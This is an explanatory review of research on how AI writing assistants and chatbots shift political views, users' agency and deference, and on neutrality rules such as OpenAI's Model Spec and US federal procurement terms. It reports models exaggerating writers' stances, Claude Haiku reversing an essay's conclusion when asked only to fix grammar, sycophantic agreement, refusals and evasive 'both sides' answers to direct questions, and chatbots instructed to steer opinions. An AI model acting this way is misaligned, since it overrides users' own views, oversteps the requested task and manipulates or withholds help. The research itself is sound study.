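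People usually start a text by searching their memory for something to say. In the interviews, suggestions often interrupted that search. They appeared after a pause of a second or two, which is when a writer is likely to be thinking. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call the result reactive writing and divide it into three steps:

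1. A suggestion draws the writer's attention away from an unfinished thought.
2. The writer decides whether to include it, usually by asking "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?"
3. The writer adapts it, by changing the wording or adding a personal example, but usually keeps the main idea.

Writers can agree with every suggestion and still end up with an essay they hadn't intended to write. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Such suggestions can be true without contradicting the writer's own view, since social media can expose people to harassment and also help them keep in touch with friends. Some participants who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a counterargument, but the suggestion had still determined their topic.

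Even so, participants generally felt in full control, because they could reject or edit anything. They could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

The logged sessions fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, presumably because reading and judging suggestions took time. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, or by 1.65 when only the words people typed themselves were counted.

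These factors probably make the assistant's influence look greater than it was. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore affected the choice of topics, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from reading suggestions and how much from accepting them.

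### How far the findings reach

Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in all of these experiments. In the social media experiment, judges rated a sample of the full sentences the assistant suggested and found that 86% supported the intended side. Bhat and colleagues note that most commercial autocomplete systems claim to avoid overtly political content, so an ordinary email program is unlikely to suggest arguments against the death penalty.

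The writing sessions were also short, lasting only a few minutes. Both Jakesch and colleagues and Bhat and colleagues recruited paid volunteers through the online panel Prolific, who may care less about what they write than someone writing to their council. Jakesch and colleagues found a larger effect on the posts of people who finished quickly, but a clear effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

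These experiments don't show how long the shifts last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. Regular use might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the suggestions and ignore them.

### Ordinary writing tools

Models can change what people say even without instructions to take a side, though not always towards one party. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues in June and July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's rating of the issue, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until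 it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs were written judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. A model can exaggerate the views of both sides, so this effect isn't a slant towards the left or right. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but a pop-up warning that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. The writers' own opinions might also become more extreme through self-persuasion, but the researchers didn't measure this.

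In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a change in the opposite direction, toward neutrality. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and offered GPT-4o mini to 55 of them. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who had no access to it. Only 27 people were heavy users, and because they chose how much to use it, they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

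The two results may differ because of what the model knew about the writer. Röttger and colleagues' models received the writer's position, whereas someone who pastes in only a question may get a balanced essay. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Nine models wrote arguments from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and each model then tried to identify the position from its own text. GPT-5.4 recovered the strong positions at least 98% of the time and the neutral one 70% of the time, but "agree" only about 15% and "disagree" about 14%. Moderate positions were mostly identified as strong ones. No people took part in the main test, and some of the errors probably arose when the model read the argument, not when it wrote it.

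A model can change an argument even when asked only to correct grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

Developers can reduce the exaggeration, but users may not like the result. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing a model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several drafts and selecting the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by about 55%. This method also made the text seem less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

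## Users' autonomy and capacity to disagree

People can change their opinions without losing agency. A resident who stops supporting rent control after weighing sound evidence has exercised her agency, but the same change is more troubling if a chatbot left out every study that supported the policy. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only how far opinions move.

### Four tests of agency

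Philosophers often treat the problem as one of control over belief. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) compares AI's influence on beliefs with nudging, or arranging choices so that people tend to pick a particular one. A supermarket that puts snacks by the checkout doesn't force anyone to buy them, but it influences shoppers in ways they don't notice. Similarly, a person's sources of information can make it harder for them to revise a belief, even when nobody is stopping them.

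This comparison, together with the theories of democracy Coeckelbergh draws on, suggests four tests.

| Test | Question | How a chatbot could fail it on rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Does the user know what is influencing their view, and in which direction? | It has hidden instructions to favour tenants |
| Access to reasons | Can the user see and check the reasons for a claim? | It recommends a cap without saying why |
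| Alternatives | Does the user encounter the main competing views? | It never mentions housing supply |
| Objection and reply | Can the user object and get a reply that deals with the objection? | It repeats itself, or gives in immediately |

The test of objection and reply reflects two accounts of democracy. For Jürgen Habermas, citizens reason together in public, and for Chantal Mouffe, they contest one another's views.

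A text can pass one test of user autonomy and fail another. A landlords' leaflet passes the test of awareness, because everyone knows who wrote it, but it leaves out the tenants' case. Someone using a slanted writing assistant can reject every suggestion but doesn't choose which ideas it offers. Awareness doesn't guarantee protection either, since people who noticed the bias in Fisher and colleagues' chatbots were swayed about as much as those who didn't.

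Newspapers and friends also fail these tests to some extent, so the useful comparison is between the chatbot and whatever the user would otherwise have consulted.

### Coeckelbergh's argument about epistemic agency

Epistemic agency is control over how one forms and revises one's beliefs. Coeckelbergh's argument can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Democracy requires citizens to have some control over how they form and revise their political beliefs.
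2. AI reduces that control, by misleading people or by making it less likely that they encounter and consider other views.
3. AI therefore weakens citizens' political agency, and democracy with it.

*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) extends a 2022 argument, mainly about social media and search algorithms, to language models. Developers build these models to write convincing text, so users may adopt an answer without checking it and have little encouragement to revise it later.

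The argument holds even when the information is accurate. In one of Coeckelbergh's examples, adapted from another philosopher, Claire grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. An AI system then gives her statistics indicating that white people in her society tend to be more successful. The figures may be correct, but they don't show what causes the difference. Claire is still free to drop her belief, but the figures make it easier to keep. Politically slanted output can also make a belief easier to keep, even if the information in it is accurate.

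The first premise is open to two objections. In Joseph Schumpeter's minimal account of democracy, citizens only choose between competing elites, which requires little knowledge. Coeckelbergh answers that even voting presupposes some control over one's beliefs, since a brainwashed voter isn't really choosing. Philosophers also dispute whether belief is voluntary, because nobody can decide to believe that it is raining. But the argument depends only on indirect control, such as choosing what to read and whether to check it.

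The second premise is an empirical claim, and Coeckelbergh concedes that the evidence on social media is mixed, since people interested in politics often come across opposing views. Evidence on chatbots also counts against a simple version of the premise. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which people randomly assigned to research political topics with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those assigned to use ordinary internet search. This counts against the worry that chatbots leave people misinformed, but less against the worry about slant, because people can learn correct facts from a slanted text and still be swayed by its framing.

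### The argument from political de-skilling

Kudina and de Boer (2024), in *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, think the debate pays too much attention to misinformation. They argue that language models contribute to "political de-skilling", a loss of the abilities people need to engage critically and act together. They draw on Hannah Arendt's distinction between speech and language. For Arendt, people become political agents by speaking and acting among others, and their speech reveals who they are, which a merely well-formed text doesn't do. They also draw on Michel Foucault's idea of counter-conduct, meaning the ways people resist being directed by others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

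1. People become political agents by practising certain skills, such as speaking for themselves and resisting direction.
2. People who let a language model supply their political words practise these skills less.
3. Skills weaken without practice.
4. Language models can therefore weaken people's ability to act politically, even when every answer is accurate.

The second premise doesn't hold for everyone. A tenant who would never have written to the council without help may start taking part in politics because a chatbot makes it easier. The third premise is plausible, but the experiments on slanted writing suggestions lasted only minutes. Testing it would require following users for months and then measuring how well they argue unaided.

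Even if people lose a skill, it may not matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Formatting a letter to the council isn't such a skill, but working out what to say in it may well be, because many people discover what they think by trying to write it down.

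Using AI can also reduce a person's autonomy without weakening their skills. In another of Sharma and colleagues' examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a comment for a public consultation. If they send a draft that misstates their position, they have acted against their own values, even though they could have written a better comment themselves.

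Kudina and de Boer think de-skilling is avoidable. They recommend parrhesia, the ancient Greek practice of speaking frankly. In Foucault's account, parrhesia puts the speaker at risk, as when a citizen criticises a ruler. Contradicting a chatbot carries almost no risk, so it seems closer to practice for parrhesia than to parrhesia itself.

### Arguing back less

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to move each person towards the opposite of their initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

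In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people argue less with an AI because they see little point in trying to change its mind.

Tomaino's example is whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Few people care about that as much as they do about abortion or immigration, and people may defend a political view no matter who attacks it. The researchers also randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued. Something else about the belief, such as greater trust in a machine's knowledge, could have led people both to argue less and to change their minds more easily. DiGiuseppe and Robison's political experiment fits Tomaino's account, though, since people warned that ChatGPT favoured the other party argued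 more and changed their minds less.

Nogueira and colleagues found that many models readily concede a point when simulated users argue with them, so the belief that AI can't be persuaded is only partly right. Still, it is reasonable not to bother trying to persuade a chatbot, because its concession changes nothing outside the conversation, whereas a neighbour who changes her mind may vote differently.

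Arguing lets people find out whether their view can withstand criticism. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* distinguishes counterarguing, which attacks the opposing message, from bolstering, which supports one's existing view. A tenant who responds to a chatbot's argument about housing supply only by bolstering might recall her neighbours' evictions and never consider whether the argument is right.

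People can also object silently. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* measured this by asking participants whether they had looked for flaws in the replies or thought of ways they disagreed. A short chat transcript therefore doesn't prove that the user accepted everything in it.

Other studies differ on whether it matters that people think they are talking to an AI. Reason describes debates in which people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI, perhaps because losing to a machine hurts less. But Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes a study in which 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one, whether they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or a layperson. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* also reports that the effect doesn't depend on people recognising that they are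 talking to an AI. In a study of health conspiracies, the AI label seems to have made the conversations slightly less persuasive. These last three studies concern questions of fact, where good evidence may matter more than its source. The label could matter more for opinions, but none of these experiments directly compared opinions with questions of fact.

### Lower confidence that lasts

A conversation can make someone less sure of their position without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people who talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and the economy. The researchers instructed the model to strengthen the person's view, weaken it or talk about something non-political. Attempts to weaken views made people less confident for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

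Sevi and Mekik appear to describe the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*. They report that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points on average and that 1,293 people completed both waves. If it is the same experiment, about a third of the participants missed the second wave, and those who returned may have reacted differently from those who didn't.

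The asymmetry may partly reflect the scale. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points but can lose 90, and people tend to be confident about issues they care about. Other evidence shows that AI can reinforce existing views. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer and colleagues in which AI-written messages most strongly affected people who already supported the policy. But Willer's participants read a message instead of having a conversation, and the researchers measured support for a policy, not confidence.

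A user can become less confident in a belief without losing agency. If a resident is almost certain that a rent cap will reduce evictions, and her only evidence is one news story, she ought to become less sure after hearing a good objection. But she ought to stay just as sure if she has studied the question for years and the chatbot merely wears her down. An average drop of 4 points could reflect either case, so researchers could check whether people lose more confidence in poorly supported beliefs than in well-supported ones.

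### Openness or a lowered guard?

Arguing less can also be a sign of listening. Walsh describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read a message opposing their own view on a policy. Everyone in each experiment read the same text, but some were told that people wrote it and others that an AI did. Those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive. In one experiment they were more willing to share the message and look for more information, and in another they felt less hostility towards the other side.

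Tormala says people often refuse to listen to a political opponent because they assume the opponent is ignorant, biased and trying to win. Someone who stops composing a reply and considers the argument may be exercising more agency. Tomaino's participants may have been more open in this way.

The difference depends on whether people still tell good arguments from bad ones. The invented figures below show the share of people who accept an argument.

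| Source people believe they are reading | Strong argument | Weak argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| AI, if the label makes people more open | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| AI, if the label lowers their guard | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

People accept strong arguments more often in both AI rows, so an experiment with only strong arguments couldn't distinguish openness from reduced scrutiny. Researchers would have to vary the source label and argument quality independently. The Stanford experiments varied the label, and Tormala notes that they don't address whether the information is accurate.

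Some evidence suggests that people become less critical when they use chatbots. A study by He and colleagues found that people followed a fact-checking chatbot's verdicts on headlines both when they were correct and when they were wrong. But few people can check a headline from memory, so they may have been reasonably relying on a source that was usually right.

Other evidence supports the more optimistic reading. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, argues that persuasion through facts is "good news for human reasonableness". *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that the people most open to persuasion trusted language models more, but also had a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking). This is evidence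 against the idea that people change their minds only because they have stopped thinking. Stafford's argument is weaker when the facts are wrong, and the most persuasive chatbots tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made the largest share of inaccurate claims.

According to Tormala, people are more receptive to AI partly because they believe it isn't biased and isn't trying to persuade them. The first belief is false if the chatbot has a political slant, and the second is false if it has instructions to persuade. People who listen for those reasons fail the awareness test, even if they weigh the argument carefully.

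### Deference in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose what participants talk about. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often people hand over their judgment in everyday use. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since it is rarely possible to tell someone's real values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

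For value judgments, this means the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as "tell me if I'm a good person" | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | About 1 in 2,100 |

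Together, these make up about 2% of all conversations, many of which are about subjects such as software, where questions of value seldom arise. Deference must therefore be more common among people who do ask about values.

In "society and culture", the category closest to politics, between 5% and 6% of conversations showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with 8% to 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. The category is broader than politics, and the 5% to 6% figure also includes false beliefs and delegated actions, so it isn't a rate of political deference. Most of the moral verdicts were about people in the user's own life, although some were about public figures and institutions.

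In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, and they rarely pushed back. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't always harmful, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. A user who asks Claude which side is right about rent control knows that Claude is influencing them. Passing the other tests depends on Claude giving reasons, presenting the competing view and responding to objections.

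Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on a value judgment or a script that wasn't really theirs, but people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that trains a model on users' immediate approval could therefore encourage deference by accident. The potential for disempowerment in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were giving ratings.

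Claude also did the classifying, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. This is a lenient check on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The count of severe cases, which are rare, is therefore the least certain. The researchers detected no case in the main sample in which a user's value judgment had actually been distorted, but they could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation.

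### Designs that invite disagreement

Developers could make it easier for users to disagree. Delacroix, in *Designing with Uncertainty*, proposes showing users side-by-side answers from several models trained on different data, so they can see that a value judgment could have been different. She also distinguishes uncertainty that more information could remove, such as how many flats a rent cap prevented from being built, from uncertainty about how to interpret a situation, such as whether the cap is fair. A chatbot could tell users which kind of uncertainty applies to their question.

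The choice of models to compare matters because most chat models lean the same way on political questionnaires, and three similar answers side by side could make a disputed view look like a consensus. Letting users choose a chatbot's slant would make them more aware of it, but could also stop them from seeing other views. Delacroix's proposal is theoretical, and she cites research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

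How people express disagreement seems to affect how open others are to their views. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, counterarguments made people more open to other views when they used evidence instead of emotion and when their tone was respectful. Whether the argument came from someone in the reader's own party made no significant difference.

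A chatbot could also ask questions instead of making a case. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which one chatbot encouraged people to reflect on their views. Argyle et al. (2025), who ran the experiment, found that all their approaches moved people towards the intended side, and that interactive ones worked little better than a single generic message. A chatbot that asks questions may therefore give users more room to think, but it can still steer their views.

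Being able to disagree with a chatbot doesn't help users much if it handles objections badly. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, consultants challenged a language model's advice on a business case. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. Sycophantic models have the opposite fault and change their answers too easily. Researchers could test for both faults by giving a chatbot a sound objection and an unsound one to the same claim, and checking whether it changes its answer only for the sound one.

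## Arguments and rules about neutrality

A developer who wants a less slanted chatbot has to decide how it should behave. Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can completely follow the obvious instruction to "be neutral."

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

The argument that models can't be fully neutral is partly technical, since they learn from slanted text and slanted human judgments. It is also philosophical, since neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility and so can't be neutral towards people who reject them. Every available position, including the centre and silence, helps someone. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.

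The point about verification is the weakest, because researchers can compare a model's answers to matched requests without knowing anyone's intentions or predicting consequences. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible. When justifying political principles, a model could avoid claiming that one way of life is better than another, provided people accept tolerance as a starting point.

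There are good reasons to want a model to be neutral, since neutrality leaves decisions to users and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. But some users prefer a chatbot with opinions, and companies have free speech rights of their own. The quality of information can also differ between political sides, so a model that gives both sides equal space may have to include misinformation.

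Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Suppose one answer about rent control gives 55% of its space to tenants' arguments and another gives them 90%. People may disagree about whether the fair share is 40%, 50% or 60%, but the first answer is closer to all three. A developer can therefore reduce slant without deciding exactly what counts as neutral.

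### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems on the market.

| Technique | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, even if they are asking about their rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Users may be confused or take a fact as an endorsement |
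| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and answers become long or falsely balanced |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still sway readers |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers all users alike | Answers ignore individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their bias | Users see fewer opposing views |
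| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. They rate only refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality as safe, and these are also the only three they rate as poor for agency. This pattern follows partly from their narrow definition of agency, which counts against any technique that withholds something.

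### Four aims applied to two questions

Developers mostly choose among four aims: refusing, presenting both sides, treating the sides symmetrically, and stating the best-supported view. The effects of each aim depend on the question. "Should the city adopt rent control?" is contested and depends partly on values, while "Are human activities the main cause of recent global warming?" is a factual question that scientists have settled.

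| Aim | Rent control | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Evasion: the user learns nothing about the policy | Evasion: the refusal suggests that the answer is in doubt |
| Present both sides | Works well if the arguments are well chosen | False balance |
| Treat sides symmetrically | Tenants and landlords get equally good help | False balance, if the model argues both cases with equal confidence |
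| State the best-supported view | Accurate about effects, but partial if it ends in a recommendation | Works well |

Symmetry concerns how two answers compare, not what either should contain, so two misleading essays or two refusals can satisfy it as well as two honest essays can. It is most useful when the user has already chosen a side and wants help with a speech or letter, and it offers little guidance when someone wants to know whether a claim is true.

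Presenting both sides can be a mistake even on questions that seem easy. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of them and avoided another 17%. GPT-4o answered 65% directly. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and its labels matched people's only 75% of the time in a small check, so the exact shares are uncertain. The researchers themselves decided that human rights need no opposing view, and some governments would dispute that.

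*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests separating facts from values instead of presenting "both sides". A chatbot asked about rent control could describe the best-supported findings on evictions and housing supply, then explain that a rent cap looks better to people who care most about current tenants' security and worse to those who care most about newcomers' chances of finding a flat.

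This seems the best available answer to a mixed question, but the developer still has to decide which findings are settled and which values to mention. For example, a model that mentions tenants' security and newcomers' access, but not landlords' property rights, has already narrowed the debate.

### Labels and competing models

Developers could tell users how a model leans instead of making it neutral. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues. It would also describe possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who evaluated the model. Different countries and languages would have separate labels.

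Such a label would have the same problems as the tests behind it. A model's position depends on the form of the question and the apparent user, so a label would need to show a range. Disclosure may not protect users much either, since warnings about a writing assistant's bias didn't stop people's opinions from shifting. Citing sources lets readers check individual claims, but not see which sources the chatbot left out.

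A market of differently slanted models would rely on competition, much as a country's newspapers can balance one another. Fisher and colleagues trace this idea to the US judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that truth emerges from competition between ideas. They express the condition formally as

Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

which means that the models' answers to a question x must vary by more than some threshold k.

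Models can vary in their political slant without balancing each other. On a scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right), three models at −1, 0 and +1 have a variance of 2/3, but so do three models at −3, −2 and −1, which are all on the left. Variance also ignores how many people use each model. If 95% of users choose the same model, the others do little to balance what the public reads.

Fisher and colleagues wrote that the market wasn't yet diverse because most models leaned left. In 2026 Grok took conservative positions in several tests, so there is now more variety. But people may choose a chatbot for its price or coding ability and get its political lean along with it.

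### Letting users choose a slant

The political economist Andrew Hall proposes that a single chatbot offer users the choice. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall imagines a user asking whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. A chatbot that silently personalises its answers might infer from earlier conversations that the user supports trans rights, and then make only the case against restrictions. The user would probably find the answer convincing and might never learn that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines.

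Hall would rather have users choose a perspective openly. He built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of political perspectives. He also sketches three designs for commercial chatbots:

- An invitation after the answer to see it from a named perspective. This is the least intrusive, but users may ignore it.
- Side-by-side answers from different perspectives. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and someone has to pick the perspectives.
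- A persona that the user selects in advance. This is the most explicit choice, but it is a nuisance for people who rarely discuss politics, and they may forget what they selected.

To avoid caricatures, companies could ask political groups to write the personas or base them on published speeches.

Hall's main argument against silent personalisation is that models are bad at guessing what users want. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. A person who asks an angry question may be testing an idea rather than looking for support, but such a model will tend to agree. Hall discloses that Meta, which develops its own models, pays him for consulting.

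Letting users choose a chatbot's political slant from a menu could entrench political division. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people chose the fact-checking chatbot that matched their politics. Hall himself raises the problem of echo chambers and doesn't resolve it. An argument for the menu is that users can't question a slant they don't know about, and can try a different perspective only if the chatbot offers one.

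A menu of political personas could create more slant than it replaces. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT accounts, memory barely moved answers towards the user's party. A persona that argues like a committed conservative or progressive would presumably move them much further. Side-by-side answers avoid some of this risk because every user sees at least two views. In Hall's surveys, members of both parties liked neutral answers best, which suggests that the default answer matters more than the menu.

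Hall presents no data on how the designs affect users. Companies could randomly assign people to a neutral chatbot, a menu or silent personalisation. After some months, they could test whether people in each group can state the other side's best argument, and how hostile they feel towards that side.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later principle, "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and should not steer them with an agenda.

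Objectivity is only a default in OpenAI's Model Spec. The document sets a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules as they stood in February 2025 and places objectivity at the user level, so users and developers can override it. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay, and a campaign group can build a one-sided chatbot. The list also includes a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, but it may be hard to distinguish a campaign's chatbot from targeted manipulation.

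OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the chain of command as a way to respect human autonomy. If models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to let users override a default, but OpenAI still has to choose the default. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a similar point about the rule that models should include important context. People who disagree about an issue often disagree about which context is important.

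### US rules for federal purchases

No US federal rule requires the chatbots that the public uses to be politically neutral. The rules that exist cover language models that the government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke" is a mostly critical term for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order sets out two principles:

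- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception in the second principle fits Hall's menu better than it fits silent personalisation, because users haven't requested a slant that a model infers from their old conversations and can't easily see it.

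The word "intentionally" limits the rule to deliberate choices, but much of the measured slant seems to be an unplanned result of training. A developer that used Gaebler and colleagues' training method to correct a left lean could even break the rule, because it would be building in a partisan judgment on purpose.

On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry out the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. They must change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although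 OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its contracts in May. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for tenders and contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory.

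The March 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their models followed the principles. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft dropped the commercial efforts qualification, so contractors would have to ensure compliance. Companies objected, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes an industry coalition as saying that contractors who resell or operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

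The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies as a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The order and OMB's memo remain in force, so the clause's softer wording doesn't release agencies from the two principles.

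### How companies show compliance

Companies show compliance mainly through their own documents. At a minimum, OMB requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency can ask for more, such as the system prompt, details of content filters, or the results of bias tests. OMB's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics, as do the tests by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

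OMB sets no passing score, so two agencies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model complies.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the reliance on companies' own evaluations. She would prefer independent tests, which she notes an earlier OMB memo on buying AI required. She also objects that large existing contracts are mostly not covered by the new terms. One of them supplies Grok to agencies for 18 months from September 2025. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing outputs that made claims about "white genocide" and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. The public can't see whether the government's version behaves the same way.

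### Whose idea of neutrality?

A government that tests for neutrality has to define it, and the definition can favour one side. The order gives only one example of an "ideological dogma", which is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). People disagree about whether DEI programmes are a response to discrimination or a form of it, so calling DEI a dogma takes a side. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

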